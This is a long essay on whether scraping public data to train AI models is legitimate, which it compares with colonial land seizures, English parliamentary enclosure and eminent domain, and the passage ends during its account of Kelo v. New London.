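# Taking Public Data to Train AI Models: Claims of Legitimacy, Historical Parallels and Remedies

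## What is taken to train a frontier model, and what would make the taking legitimate?

Companies that build generative AI models, the programs behind chatbots and image generators, train them on large amounts of text, images, audio and video, mostly from the public internet and partly from books. They seldom ask the people who made this material. They rely on exceptions in copyright law, or on the idea that anyone who publishes a page without restricting access has accepted that machines will copy it. Authors, publishers and artists dispute this, both in and out of court. In the best-known case, which the New York Times brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, all three parties presented their arguments to a judge in September 2026, hoping for a ruling before any trial, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026).

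States have long taken things from people without their consent, and have usually offered a justification, such as that the land belonged to nobody or that the public needed it more. The arguments for training AI models on other people's work resemble some of these justifications and differ from others, most obviously because copying a page leaves the original in place. The dispute also mixes the question of whether the law allows the copying with the separate question of whether it is justified to the people whose work and lives it draws on. Both answers depend on what the developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, actually do.

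### From a web page to a model

Like Company, a Hungarian press publisher, ran a story about a celebrity's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. When a user asked about it, Google's chatbot Gemini reproduced substantial parts of the text. The publisher sued, and alleges that Google trained on its content without a licence. A Budapest court referred questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which Philipp Hacker discusses in Verfassungsblog's *Copyright, AI, and the Future of Internet Search before the CJEU* (2025). Only Google could retrace what happened to this story, but courts and regulators have described in detail what usually happens to articles used for training.

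The taking starts with a crawler, a program that fetches a page, saves what the server sends back, and follows its links to other pages. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers. Many developers also use Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that anyone can download. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.10 billion pages from 40.8 million hosts, gathered in about two weeks, with 479 million addresses that none of its earlier crawls had visited. The archive stores the raw page and, separately, the text extracted from it, so it holds two copies of an article before any AI developer downloads it.

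The developer works from the copy it downloads, and makes further copies each time engineers move the files to other storage or convert their format, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*. Automated filters then remove duplicates, error messages and low-quality text. The makers of one large image collection discarded 90 per cent of the 50 billion image-and-caption pairs they began with. Cleaning software strips "next" buttons, "Read more" links and like counts from the remaining pages, and sometimes the byline and copyright notice too. Meta told a court that it had removed copyright notices along with other repetitive text, as standard practice. Engineers also mix sources and may repeat the ones they value, such as Wikipedia, so that a favoured document appears several times in the final dataset.

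Software next makes a tokenised copy of the text, because neural networks compute with numbers. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed dictionary. During training, the model processes these numbers in batches. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual next token. The program then adjusts the weights, the model's internal numbers, to make the correct token slightly more probable. The machines hold temporary copies in memory during training.

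In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic in a California federal court. The law firm Finnegan quotes the court's June 2025 *Order on Fair Use* as listing four kinds of copy for each work that Anthropic selected: a working copy, a cleaned copy, a tokenised copy that engineers duplicated repeatedly during training, and a "compressed" copy inside the finished model. The judge assumed, for the ruling, that the compressed copy existed. The plaintiffs had not alleged that Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, ever gave their text to users.

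Developers dispute that last copy more than any other. Google told the Copyright Office that the model contains no copy of the training data, and for most of the material the file sizes support this. The image model Stable Diffusion takes up about 4 gigabytes, while the smallest version of the image set that its critics and defenders cite takes up around 80,000. But models do store some passages. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation, where the weights store a piece of training data in some form, from extraction, where the model outputs it. Researchers accept a match as proof only if it runs to at least 50 tokens, roughly 37 words, because shorter ones may be coincidence. Cooper wrote the note to criticise a widely cited 2026 paper that counted runs of five words, so some of the percentages in circulation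 are suspect. In sounder work, Cooper and colleagues extracted the whole of the first Harry Potter novel, nearly word for word, from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) researchers recovered long passages of copyrighted books from four commercial models.

A model is much less likely to have memorised a local news item about dolphins than Harry Potter. Duplicates in the training data make memorisation more likely, so a wire story that two hundred newspapers ran is more likely to be memorised than a story on one Hungarian site. A close match in a chatbot's answer also does not prove that the model trained on the text. Many chatbots search the web when a user asks something and add the results to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. This makes a new copy when the chatbot answers, and Gemini may have produced its dolphin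 summary this way.

### Where the data comes from, and what developers disclose

Most of the data used to train frontier models comes from web crawls. Scraped collections such as Common Crawl made up 82 per cent of the training mix, by weight, for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. A single publisher can be a major source. In its complaint, as described in *The Data Wall Is Here*, The New York Times alleges that its site supplied over 100 million tokens to a filtered 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, more than any other source except Wikipedia and a US patent database.

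Developers value books because they are long, edited and full of facts. A language model that Google researchers described in 2022 was trained on 4 million books, which made up about a fifth of its training data. Some books come from shadow libraries, websites that offer pirated copies free. The Bartz court found that Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from such sites, and that the company had also bought printed books, removed their bindings and scanned the pages. Anthropic did this to build a library of "all the books in the world" and keep it "forever".

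Some companies train on their own users' data. Meta uses Facebook data, and OpenAI uses ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out. Others have taken data from platforms they don't own, using software to download millions of video or subtitle files from YouTube. Companies also license archives from publishers and specialist data firms to fill some of the gaps.

Outsiders learned much of this from lawsuits and leaks. The EU's AI Act now requires companies that provide general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, partly so that rightholders can enforce their rights. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format. In March 2026 OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy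 Press. Enforcement began on 2 August, and all three have since published summaries. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, give the public only a limited account of the training data.

| | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Text | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens |
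| Images | More than 1 billion | More than 1 billion |
| Audio and video | More than 1 million hours of each | None |
| Public datasets named | Common Crawl | Common Crawl |
| Period of crawling | About March 2013 to May 2026 | March 2024 to July 2026 |
| Websites crawled | Broad categories only | Broad categories only |
| Private archives | Through "partnerships" | Through commercial licences |
| User data | ChatGPT and Codex use, subject to opt-outs | Chats and coding sessions that users allow or send as feedback |
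| Other | Material that professionals wrote for the purpose | "Acquired physical texts" |

Ten trillion tokens is about 7.4 trillion words, or 74 million books of 100,000 words each. A 500-word article would be less than one part in ten billion of that. No single page makes a noticeable difference to the model, but the model is built entirely from such pages, so it is hard to say what any one contributor is owed.

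Neither company lists the sites it crawled. Under "most relevant domain names", Anthropic gives kinds of site and says they include addresses ending in .com, .org and .net. Like Company could not learn from such a summary whether a crawler had copied its pages. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin has found 80 summaries and 46 models that lack one (*GPAI Training Transparency*). It gives both companies' summaries a D+ for usefulness, using a method from *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). The French developer Pleias got an A+ for one of its summaries, so fuller disclosure is feasible, although Pleias trains on openly licensed text and has less reason to withhold details.

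OpenAI writes that it "does not pursue partnerships solely for access to publicly available data". Under this policy, a publisher that left its pages open has nothing to sell OpenAI unless the company also wants to display its articles in ChatGPT, whereas a publisher that kept its archive closed can sell access to it.

### One page, several claims

The publisher is the first party that could object to the copying of the dolphin story, because copyright protects the wording. Copyright doesn't protect the news itself, so anyone may repeat that a celebrity wants dolphins in Lake Balaton. Developers rely heavily on this distinction, arguing that a model learns facts and statistical relationships and does not keep the expression. EU law also gives press publishers a separate right over the online use of their articles by platforms and search engines, except for single words and very short extracts.

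The celebrity has a different claim, under European data protection law. The GDPR covers any information that identifies a person, directly or indirectly, even when it is on an open web page. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, confirms this in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) and warns that a company cannot easily delete personal data from a model once it is trained. A reader who commented on the story under her own name has the same protection. The publisher can license its copyright to Google, but it can't waive her data protection rights.

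Contract is a third ground. A site's terms of use may forbid scraping, even of material that nobody holds copyright in. Other sites license their content with conditions. Wikipedia's text, for example, can often be reused with attribution and on the same terms. But a contract binds only those who have agreed to it, and courts have differed on whether a crawler's operator has agreed to a site's terms without clicking "accept".

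Suppose the story had ended with an old fishermen's song from the villages round the lake. The song has no known author, and any copyright in it expired long ago. The villagers may still consider it theirs and have views on who should sing it and for what purpose. Copyright law does little for them because it protects the work of identifiable authors for a fixed term. Indigenous peoples make similar claims over languages, designs and medical knowledge, and of all the claims on a page, these have the least legal support.

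So "publicly available" describes only access. Public data is material that anyone can reach online, whether or not someone holds rights in it. The public domain consists of works that copyright no longer protects, or never did. Jane Austen's novels are both. The dolphin story is public data under copyright, while an unpublished medieval manuscript in a locked archive is in the public domain but is not public data. The Copyright Office warns that "publicly available" does not mean "authorized". Its example is the Pile, a popular training collection that contained both Wikipedia and Books3, a set of 196,640 books from an unauthorised file-sharing source. Developers could train only on public domain works, but these tend to be old, and models that learn from them do worse on modern language.

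### Lawful and legitimate

An act is legal if a rule in force permits it. Its legitimacy depends on whether the rule and the act are justified to the people they affect. Legality and legitimacy usually go together, but an act can have either one without the other.

Suppose a scholar recorded the fishermen's song in 1900 and all rights in the recording have lapsed. In most countries a company may train a voice model on it and sell the imitations. This is legal but not legitimate, because the villagers, whose great-grandparents sang for a scholar's collection, could fairly say that nobody has given them any reason to accept it. Conversely, suppose a film enthusiast finds the last decaying print of a 1950s feature, fails to trace any owner, digitises it and puts it online. She has very probably infringed copyright, but it is hard to name anyone she has wronged.

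If an elected parliament has weighed the interests and permitted training on public data, that is a strong justification to the people who elect it. They need not all agree, just as taxes can be legitimate even for people who voted against them. The justification is weaker for people abroad, whose work is also taken. When an American judge decides whether training is fair use, the US defence that permits some unlicensed copying, the decision governs what American companies may do at home with the work of a Hungarian journalist who has no vote there. Legislators may also not have considered generative AI when they wrote the law. The EU's exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of text and data, dates from 2019. Hacker thinks it covers generative AI but concedes that its drafters probably did not have such models specifically in mind.

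### Four tests of title

In law, title is the right by which someone holds a thing. Appropriation means taking something for one's own use without the agreement of those who made or held it. Anyone accused of appropriation who claims good title, whether to a field or a dataset, has four questions to answer.

1. Was the thing free to take? If nobody has a claim on it, the other questions hardly arise. The difficulty is that the taker has every reason to think it was free. The facts in the dolphin story are; its wording and its readers' names are not.
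2. Who authorised the taking? The authority must have power over the thing and the people concerned, and must be someone other than the taker. A statute or a court judgment can qualify, and a company's own policy cannot.
3. Did the holders agree? Agreement requires that they knew of the taking and could have refused it. A signed licence is the easy case and silence the hard one, the more so while publishers cannot find out whether a crawler has copied their pages.
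4. What did the holders or the public get in return? Payment to the holders and a benefit to everyone are different answers, and a taker may offer the second because it is cheaper. Profit for the taker does not count.

Strength on one test can make up for weakness on another. Where the holders have freely signed a licence, it matters little who else approved. Where the thing was not free and the holders never agreed, legitimacy depends on authority and return, and both need to be strong. For example, a railway that buys a farmer's field against his will acts under a statute and pays him the value of the land. When Anthropic downloaded books from pirate sites, it had no statute authorising it and paid the holders nothing. The ordinary crawl of the open web is harder to judge. Developers carry it out under legal exceptions whose reach the courts are still deciding. The people whose work is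 taken mostly don't know about it, and in return they get a product that they may use, often for a fee.

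## On what legal grounds did colonial powers take inhabited land?

European states that took land from the people living on it usually justified doing so with a papal grant, a royal charter, a treaty or a judgment. Most of these documents contain some answer to the four questions about title, but they were often written for rival European powers, and the people on the land heard the answer late, if at all.

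### A gift from the pope

In May 1493, two months after Columbus returned from his first voyage, Pope Alexander VI's *Inter caetera* gave the Spanish monarchs every land, found or still to be found, beyond a line a hundred leagues west of the Azores and Cape Verde. He reasoned that God had given St Peter authority on earth, that each pope inherited it, and that the pope must use it to spread the Christian faith. He wrote that the people Columbus had met believed in a Creator and seemed ready to convert, and that the Spanish monarchs intended both to rule and to convert them. He concluded that he could give Spain their countries, "together with all their dominions, cities, camps, places, and villages".

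This papal letter, or bull, acknowledges that the land was inhabited by "very many peoples living in peace". It excepts only lands that a Christian king or prince already possessed at Christmas 1492, so the inhabitants' own possession didn't count unless they had a Christian ruler. They would receive missionaries in return for their countries. Alexander threatened to excommunicate other Europeans who went there to trade without Spain's permission, but he made no threat against anyone in the Americas.

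Twenty years later the jurist Juan López de Palacios Rubios turned the argument into a speech for conquistadors to read aloud before they attacked. *El Requerimiento* (1513), "the requirement", starts with the creation of the world. It says that God put St Peter in charge of all nations, that the popes succeeded him, and that one of them donated these lands to the Spanish crown, so the listeners are already subjects of Spain and need only acknowledge it. If they do, they will keep their families and lands, and nobody will force them to convert. If they refuse or delay, the Spaniards will make war on them and enslave them, and "the deaths and losses which shall accrue from this are your fault". The speaker then asks a notary to certify that he has said this.

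The Requerimiento allowed its listeners time to deliberate and let them inspect the papal documents. But the conquistadors read it in Castilian, often without an interpreter, according to Schlager Group's *Requerimiento*, a reference entry on the document. Bartolomé de las Casas, a Dominican friar and former colonist, described soldiers reading it to one another at night, half a league from the town they meant to attack at dawn. He wrote that he did not know whether to laugh or cry at it.

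Translating the Requerimiento would not have made it a request for consent. It asserted that Spain already owned the country, so its listeners could only obey or rebel. The Spanish read it aloud so that a notary could record the reading, and that record made the war that followed look lawful. Martín Fernández de Enciso, a colonist who favoured the document, reported that leaders of the Cenú, in what is now Colombia, understood it. They agreed that there was one God, but thought the pope must have been drunk to give away what was not his, and the king mad to ask for it.

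### Vitoria's list of false titles

Francisco de Vitoria, a theologian at the University of Salamanca, reached a similar conclusion in his lecture *On the Indians* in 1539. He first asked whether the Indians had owned their lands before the Spaniards came. He thought that they had, both as individuals and as political communities, because neither unbelief nor sin deprives anyone of property, and because people with towns, laws and magistrates plainly have the use of reason. He then went through seven titles that Spaniards claimed, and rejected all of them:

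1. *The emperor rules the whole world.* He never has.
2. *The pope gave Spain the land.* The pope has no civil power over the world, and none at all over unbelievers.
3. *Spain discovered it.* Discovery gives title to things without an owner, and these had owners. The Spaniards gained no more right than the Indians would have gained by discovering Spain.
4. *The Indians refused Christianity.* Nobody has a duty to believe at the first telling, and refusal is no ground for war.
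5. *They commit grave sins.* Christian princes have no jurisdiction to punish these, even with the pope's authority.
6. *They chose Spanish rule.* They chose in fear and ignorance, with armed men standing around an unarmed crowd, and they already had rulers of their own.
7. *God gave them to Spain*, as he gave Canaan to the Israelites. Nobody has produced evidence for this.

The list covers every premise of *Inter caetera* and the Requerimiento. But Vitoria added titles that he thought could be valid. He argued that Spaniards had a natural right to travel, trade and preach, and that if the Indians resisted this by force, Spain could defend itself and, as a last resort, seize their cities. So a conqueror who lost his papal title could still send merchants or friars and cite Vitoria to justify war if the Indians resisted them by force.

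Las Casas went further and argued before a royal panel at Valladolid in 1550 that Spain could spread the faith only by peaceful persuasion. The crown responded to its critics by banning the enslavement of Indians in 1542 and replacing the word "conquest" with "pacification" in ordinances of 1573, but Spain kept the land.

### Labour and waste

After the Reformation, English colonists had no use for a pope's gift of land, but they could appeal to a philosophical argument that required no grant. In the *Second Treatise* (1689), John Locke began from the premise that God gave the earth to mankind in common. Each person nevertheless owns his own body, and so his own labour. When he gathers acorns or ploughs a field, he makes them his by mixing his labour with them. He needs nobody's consent, because people would starve if they had to wait for the consent of all mankind. Locke also held that a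 person may take only as much as he can use before it spoils, and must leave "enough, and as good" for others.

Locke thought that someone who settled in "some in-land, vacant places of America" would satisfy both. He called untilled land "waste", and estimated that a thousand acres of it in America supported its inhabitants no better than ten cultivated acres in Devon. He reckoned that labour creates at least nine tenths of the value of useful things, so a farmer who lives off ten acres instead of the hundred he would otherwise need gives ninety acres back to mankind. In Locke's view, an Indian hunter owns the deer he kills, but the forest remains common.

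Locke's argument depends on treating American and English commons differently. He accepted that nobody could enclose a common in England without the consent of the other commoners, because by law it belonged jointly to the parish. A hunting ground could likewise belong to the nation that hunts on it. Locke denied this because the inhabitants had not joined the rest of mankind in using money, and so had more land than they could use. Money explains why people want more land than they can plough themselves, but a people without money can still have rules about its own territory. Locke also required that enclosure leave "enough, and as good" for others, but a hunter who loses land can't live off his neighbour's wheat unless the neighbour shares it.

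Locke was secretary to the proprietors of Carolina from 1669 to 1675. Armitage (2004), in *John Locke, Carolina, and the Two Treatises of Government*, shows that he was also revising the colony's constitution in the summer of 1682, when he most probably wrote the chapter on property. More than half of the treatise's references to America are in that chapter. Yet the Carolina constitution stated that the natives' idolatry gave settlers "noe right to expell or use them ill". Scholars disagree about what Locke intended. Kathy Squadrito describes a generous reading, in which he did not disparage American Indians, and James Tully's opposing reading, in which he designed the argument to justify taking their land without consent.

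Whatever Locke intended, colonists used his argument this way. In Connecticut, the Mohegan tribe was asking royal commissions to recognise its title to its hunting grounds, which the colony said it had already bought. John Bulkley quoted Locke at length against the tribe in his *Preface* (1725) to a friend's book of poems. He argued that only labour begins property, and that the Mohegans lived in a state of nature because they had no common judge or settled law. He concluded that they owned only the land they had worked, "here and there a few spots". By this reasoning it didn't matter whether the colony's treaties and deeds were valid, since the tribe had never owned most of the land it was said to have sold. Bulkley admitted that he was guessing about the Mohegans' ancestors from the behaviour of their descendants.

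### Discovery as a rule among Europeans

When the US Supreme Court came to decide who could sell Indian land, Chief Justice John Marshall, in *Johnson & Graham v. M'Intosh* (1823), declined to say whether farmers may expel hunters. He rested American title on the doctrine of discovery, the rule that a European state gained title to land by finding it, subject only to the inhabitants' right to occupy. The plaintiffs traced their claim to purchases from the Illinois and Piankeshaw nations in 1773 and 1775. Both sides accepted that the chiefs had authority to sell and that their people rightfully possessed the land. M'Intosh had bought from the United States. Marshall found for M'Intosh on this reasoning:

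1. Title to land depends on the law of the nation in which it lies, and not on "abstract justice" alone.
2. To avoid wars with one another, the European powers accepted that discovery gave title against every other European power.
3. The discoverer therefore had the sole right to acquire the land from its inhabitants, by purchase or conquest.
4. The inhabitants remained "rightful occupants", but could not sell to anyone else.
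5. Britain held this right in North America, and it passed to the United States at independence.

Marshall supported the second step with a long run of royal charters, one of which granted Virginia land "from sea to sea". But an agreement among Europeans binds only Europeans. It could stop France from buying land that England had discovered, but it doesn't explain why the Piankeshaw could not sell to whom they liked. Marshall's explanation was power. "Conquest gives a title which the courts of the conqueror cannot deny," he wrote. He called it an "extravagant" pretension to treat the discovery of an inhabited country as a conquest. But he held that once a nation has held a country on that basis, and most people's property derives from it, "it becomes the law of the land, and cannot be questioned".

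Marshall held the rule lawful while conceding that it might be "opposed to natural right". He wrote sardonically that Europe's rulers "found no difficulty in convincing themselves" that civilisation and Christianity were ample compensation for the inhabitants. He then offered the rulers "some excuse, if not justification" by describing the Indians as "fierce savages" who would have left the country a wilderness. He also recorded that as farms spread, the game fled and the hunters had to follow it, which is what happened to Locke's proviso in practice.

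No Indian nation took part in the case. Heirs of one buyer were suing another, as the University of Minnesota Law Library's *Johnson v. M'Intosh* explains. The legal historian Eric Kades later mapped the two claims and found that they didn't overlap, so the parties had no real dispute. The ruling nevertheless left every Indian nation in the country with only one lawful buyer for its land, and so with little say over the price.

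### Two texts at Waitangi

In New Zealand, Britain sought the agreement of Māori chiefs. Its representative, William Hobson, presented a treaty to them at Waitangi on 5 February 1840, and they began signing it the next day. The missionary Henry Williams and his son had translated it on the night of the 4th. In the English text, the chiefs ceded "all the rights and powers of sovereignty" to the Queen. In the Māori text, they granted her *te kawanatanga katoa*, or complete government. According to NZHistory, the New Zealand government's history website, *kawanatanga* was a new word formed from the English "governor", and Māori knew it from the Bible and from the governor of New South Wales. The second article of the Māori text promised the chiefs *tino rangatiratanga*, or full chieftainship, over their lands. In Kawharu's 1989 English version, *Translation of the te reo Māori text*, the Queen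 appoints "an administrator" and wishes to preserve the chiefs' authority.

A chief who relied on the Māori text could therefore think he was keeping his own power and accepting a governor mainly to control the settlers. Most chiefs had only that text. 1News' *Te Tiriti* (2024) reports that more than 500 signed it, about 40 signed the English one, and only one of the nine copies taken around the country was in English. Te Papa, the national museum, notes that the missionary William Colenso feared the signatories did not understand what they were signing.

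British officials also relied on grounds other than the treaty. In May 1840, while they were still collecting signatures, Hobson proclaimed sovereignty over the South Island by right of discovery. Six years later the colonial secretary, Earl Grey, instructed the governor to recognise Māori ownership only of land that Māori "actually occupied" or cultivated. The Crown would take the rest, including fishing and food-gathering grounds, as "waste land". This repeated Bulkley's argument, but against people who had a signed treaty. According to NZHistory, the governor expected fierce resistance and did not carry out the order. He instead acquired land through the Crown's monopoly on buying it from Māori, which the English text of the treaty had secured.

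Still, Māori gained a written promise that they could later hold the Crown to. In 1975 New Zealand's parliament set up the Waitangi Tribunal to hear claims that the Crown had broken the treaty. The Tribunal's *Meaning of the treaty* explains that the law requires the Tribunal to decide issues raised by differences between the texts. In 2014 the Tribunal concluded that the chiefs who signed in February 1840 had not ceded sovereignty.

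### "Practically unoccupied"

Britain signed no treaty with the Aboriginal peoples of Australia. The best-known legal explanation for this came a century after the first settlement, in a dispute over ten acres taken for a park. In 1823 the governor of New South Wales had granted a settler 1,400 acres but kept the right to take back up to ten for public purposes. The government took the ten acres in 1882. William Cooper, who by then owned the estate, argued that the reservation broke the English rule against perpetuities, which limits conditions on property that may take effect in the remote future.

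On Cooper's appeal, the Privy Council in London had to decide in *Cooper v Stuart* (1889) whether that rule had applied in the colony in 1823. The judges said that a colony Britain gained by conquest or treaty already has a system of law, while a colony that consists of "territory practically unoccupied, without settled inhabitants or settled law" has none. Settlers in the second kind bring English law with them, as far as it suits their circumstances. The judges said that New South Wales "belongs to the latter class" and had no land law of its own, so English law governed all dealings in land there from the start. They accepted that the rule against perpetuities applied between private persons in New South Wales, but held that in 1823 it did not apply to the Crown's own land grants there or the reservations in them, so Cooper lost his ten acres.

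The judges had no evidence about Aboriginal law before them, and neither side had any reason to supply it. They quoted the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who wrote about an "uninhabited country", and used the word "practically" to extend his rule to a country with people in it. The judgment does not contain the phrase terra nullius, "land belonging to no one", but later lawyers used it for the status the judges had given Australia. That status allowed Britain to settle inhabited land without treaty or purchase.

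### What became of the doctrines

The International Court of Justice rejected the idea that inhabited land could be ownerless before Australia did. In December 1974 the UN General Assembly asked the court whether Western Sahara was ownerless when Spain colonised it in 1884, and in October 1975 the judges unanimously answered that it was not. They found that states at the time did not treat land as ownerless if its people had a social and political organisation, and that Spain itself had made agreements with local chiefs. The nomads of the Sahara met this standard although they had no ploughed fields or central government.

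The High Court of Australia changed Australian law in *Mabo v Queensland (No 2)* (1992). Eddie Mabo and other Meriam people claimed their land on the Murray Islands in the Torres Strait, and six of the seven judges agreed that their title had survived annexation. Justice Brennan rejected what he called the "enlarged notion of terra nullius". According to an article in The Advocate, a Canadian legal magazine, he meant treating inhabited land as legally uninhabited because its people were assumed to be too "low in the scale of social organization" to have rights in it. But the court would not question the Crown's sovereignty, and native title gave way wherever the Crown had validly granted the land to someone else. Four of the judges held that the Crown generally owed no compensation for such grants.

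The doctrine of discovery is still part of American law. The Oneida Indian Nation bought back parcels of its old reservation in New York State in the 1990s and argued that the city of Sherrill could no longer tax them. In *City of Sherrill v. Oneida Indian Nation* (2005), the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 against the Nation. Justice Ginsburg cited the doctrine in her first footnote to explain why ownership of Indian land had passed to the discovering nation and then to the states or the United States. Her main ground was delay, since two centuries had passed, most of the people in the area were not Indians, and they had built their lives on the existing arrangement. Marshall had made much the same point in 1823.

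In March 2023 two Vatican departments issued a joint statement repudiating the doctrine of discovery and declaring that it had never been part of Catholic teaching. They conceded that the papal bulls had not adequately reflected the equal dignity and rights of indigenous peoples, and blamed colonial powers for manipulating the bulls. They also cited a 1537 bull in which Paul III wrote that Indians must not lose their liberty or property, even if they were not Christians. The statement did not formally rescind *Inter caetera* or return any land.

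### The four tests applied

| Ground | Was the land free to take? | Who authorised the taking? | Did the holders agree? | What did they get in return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inter caetera* | No; the bull describes its inhabitants | A pope without power over them | Nobody asked | Missionaries |
| Requerimiento | No; it offers the listeners their own lands | The same pope, and the crown that gained | Only under threat of war | What they already had, if they submitted |
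| Labour and waste | Only if hunting grounds have no owner | Nobody; labour was enough | Locke thought it unnecessary | A share in bigger harvests, in theory |
| Discovery | Only as against other Europeans | The discovering states | Not to the rule, though sometimes to a sale | Occupancy, and a price from one buyer |
| "Practically unoccupied" | No; the description was false | The Crown | Nobody asked | English law |
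| Treaty of Waitangi | No; the treaty recognised Māori ownership | The Crown and the chiefs | Yes, but mostly to the Māori text | Promises of protection, land and authority |

Locke's argument and the Privy Council's depended on the land being free to take, and failed because it wasn't. Under the other grounds, people did hold the land, so taking it had to be justified by authority, agreement or something given in return. The authority came from the taker, the taker's allies or a pope the inhabitants had never heard of. The holders' agreement gave real support only at Waitangi, and it can justify only what the chiefs understood they were giving.

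Marshall's best argument falls outside the four tests. Once millions of people have built farms and towns on land held under a bad title, striking down that title would dispossess families who had taken nothing themselves. That is a strong reason to let the present owners stay, but not a reason to deny compensation to the people whose land it was.

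## How did states justify taking property and data from their own citizens?

When states take things from their own citizens, people usually argue about who had a say and who was paid. English villagers who lost their grazing in 1790 might have hated the law that took it, but they seldom denied that Parliament could make laws for their village. The Piankeshaw, by contrast, had never accepted that an English king could dispose of their land.

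### Enclosure by Act of Parliament

Before enclosure, farmers in much of England owned narrow strips of land scattered across large open fields. Villagers also had rights to use these fields and the surrounding meadows, woods and rough ground. They could graze animals on the stubble after harvest, cut turf for fuel, and dig stone and clay. Many of these rights rested on custom alone. Enclosure ended these common rights and replaced the strips with compact, fenced private farms.

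Landowners could enclose land by private agreement, but a whole parish only if every one of them agreed. An Act of Parliament could overrule those who refused. Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2024), in *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures*, describe the procedure:

1. The landowners who wanted enclosure hired a lawyer to draft a Bill, held a public meeting, and fixed their petition to the church door on three summer Sundays.
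2. They sent Parliament the petition with a list of the parish's landowners, which gave the value of each holding and stated whether its owner consented, dissented or was neutral.
3. A committee of MPs checked the Bill against Parliament's procedural rules and, if it passed, recommended it for a vote.
4. The Act appointed commissioners, usually three, whom the Bill had named. They had the land mapped, heard claims, and published an award that gave each successful claimant a plot, or allotment.

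Parliament measured consent to enclosure by the value of the land people owned, not by the number of owners. It set no official threshold until 1836, when a general Act required two thirds. Before that the working rule was three quarters or four fifths, and some Bills passed with less. A squire who owned four fifths of a parish could enclose it even if the forty smallholders who owned the rest all objected. Labourers who kept a cow on the common but owned no land were not counted.

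The commissioners were generally careful. At Kingston Deverill in Wiltshire they took more than three years, and anyone who disliked a decision could appeal to the courts. But they could compensate only the rights that people could prove. At Barton-upon-Humber in Lincolnshire, the tithe owners, who could claim a tenth of the parish's produce, received land in exchange. A cottager who cut turf because his father had done so might have no proof of his right, and could end up without compensation.

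Even a successful claim could ruin a farmer, because the landowners shared the cost of the survey, the fences and the new roads, which averaged at least £12 an acre. A farmer with 20 acres therefore owed £240 at enclosure, almost five times his farm's yearly income. Those who couldn't borrow had to sell. After Barton's enclosure, three families owned 63 per cent of the parish.

Parliament passed 5,265 enclosure Acts between 1604 and 1914, 3,828 of them between 1750 and 1819, according to the UK Parliament's *Key dates*. Heldring and colleagues, using a different method, count 5,383. The UK Parliament's *Enclosing the land* estimates that the Acts covered 6.8 million acres, just over a fifth of England. Historians had to reconstruct that total because official records were incomplete. In 1911 a minister told an MP that his department had no record of the acreage enclosed before 1845 (Hansard,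 1911).

Supporters of enclosure argued that it produced larger harvests, and historians still disagree about how much larger. Arthur Young, who toured English farms at the time, put the gain in wheat yields at 50 per cent. The economic historian Robert Allen analysed 231 farms from Young's tour and found no significant gain in productivity, while Michael Turner estimated a gain of about 25 per cent. Comparing enclosed and open villages can mislead, because landowners chose whether to petition for enclosure, and those who had already enclosed piecemeal had the least to gain.

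Heldring and colleagues tried to get round this by using differences in the share of petitions that committees of MPs passed. They estimate that an Act raised wheat yields by 45 per cent in parishes where the chance of success swayed the decision to enclose. Their estimate for the average parish is 75 to 78 per cent lower, at about 10 per cent. They also found that enclosure made landholding much more unequal and that more people moved away.

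Karl Marx called enclosure robbery, and the historian E. P. Thompson called it "class robbery, played according to fair rules of property and law". Most scholars now think that the commissioners were rarely corrupt, but this weakens Marx's charge more than Thompson's, which was that property owners had written the rules. They had done so when fewer than a tenth of the population could vote and most seats went uncontested. Larger harvests don't settle whether enclosure was fair either, because if it made the land so much more productive, the new owners could have afforded to pay the turf-cutters. Enclosure is still a byword for taking what people hold in common, and the legal scholar James Boyle calls the expansion of intellectual property a "second enclosure".

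### Public use and just compensation

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution allows the government to take private property only "for public use" and with "just compensation". Americans call this power eminent domain, and the British call it compulsory purchase. The government doesn't need the owner's consent, which would justify the transfer in a sale, so these two conditions have to justify it instead.

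American courts have made the first condition, public use, easy to meet. In 2000 the city of New London, Connecticut, approved a plan to redevelop a district next to a site owned by the drug company Pfizer, expecting more than 1,000 new jobs and higher tax revenue. Its agent bought land from willing sellers and set out to take the rest, including Susette Kelo's house. She and other owners argued that a private development was not a public use. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that economic development qualified. Justice O'Connor warned in her dissent, reprinted by Open Casebook, that "nearly all real property is susceptible to condemnation on the Court's theory".

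The developer then failed to obtain financing and abandoned the project, according to the O'Connor Institute's *Kelo v. New London*. Pfizer closed its campus in 2010 (Planning Magazine, 2025). The land stood empty for almost twenty years, until the city offered a housing developer tax breaks, according to Reason's *New London Gives $6.5 Million in Tax Breaks to Developer*. None of this made the taking unlawful, because the courts ask whether officials could reasonably expect a public benefit at the time of the taking.

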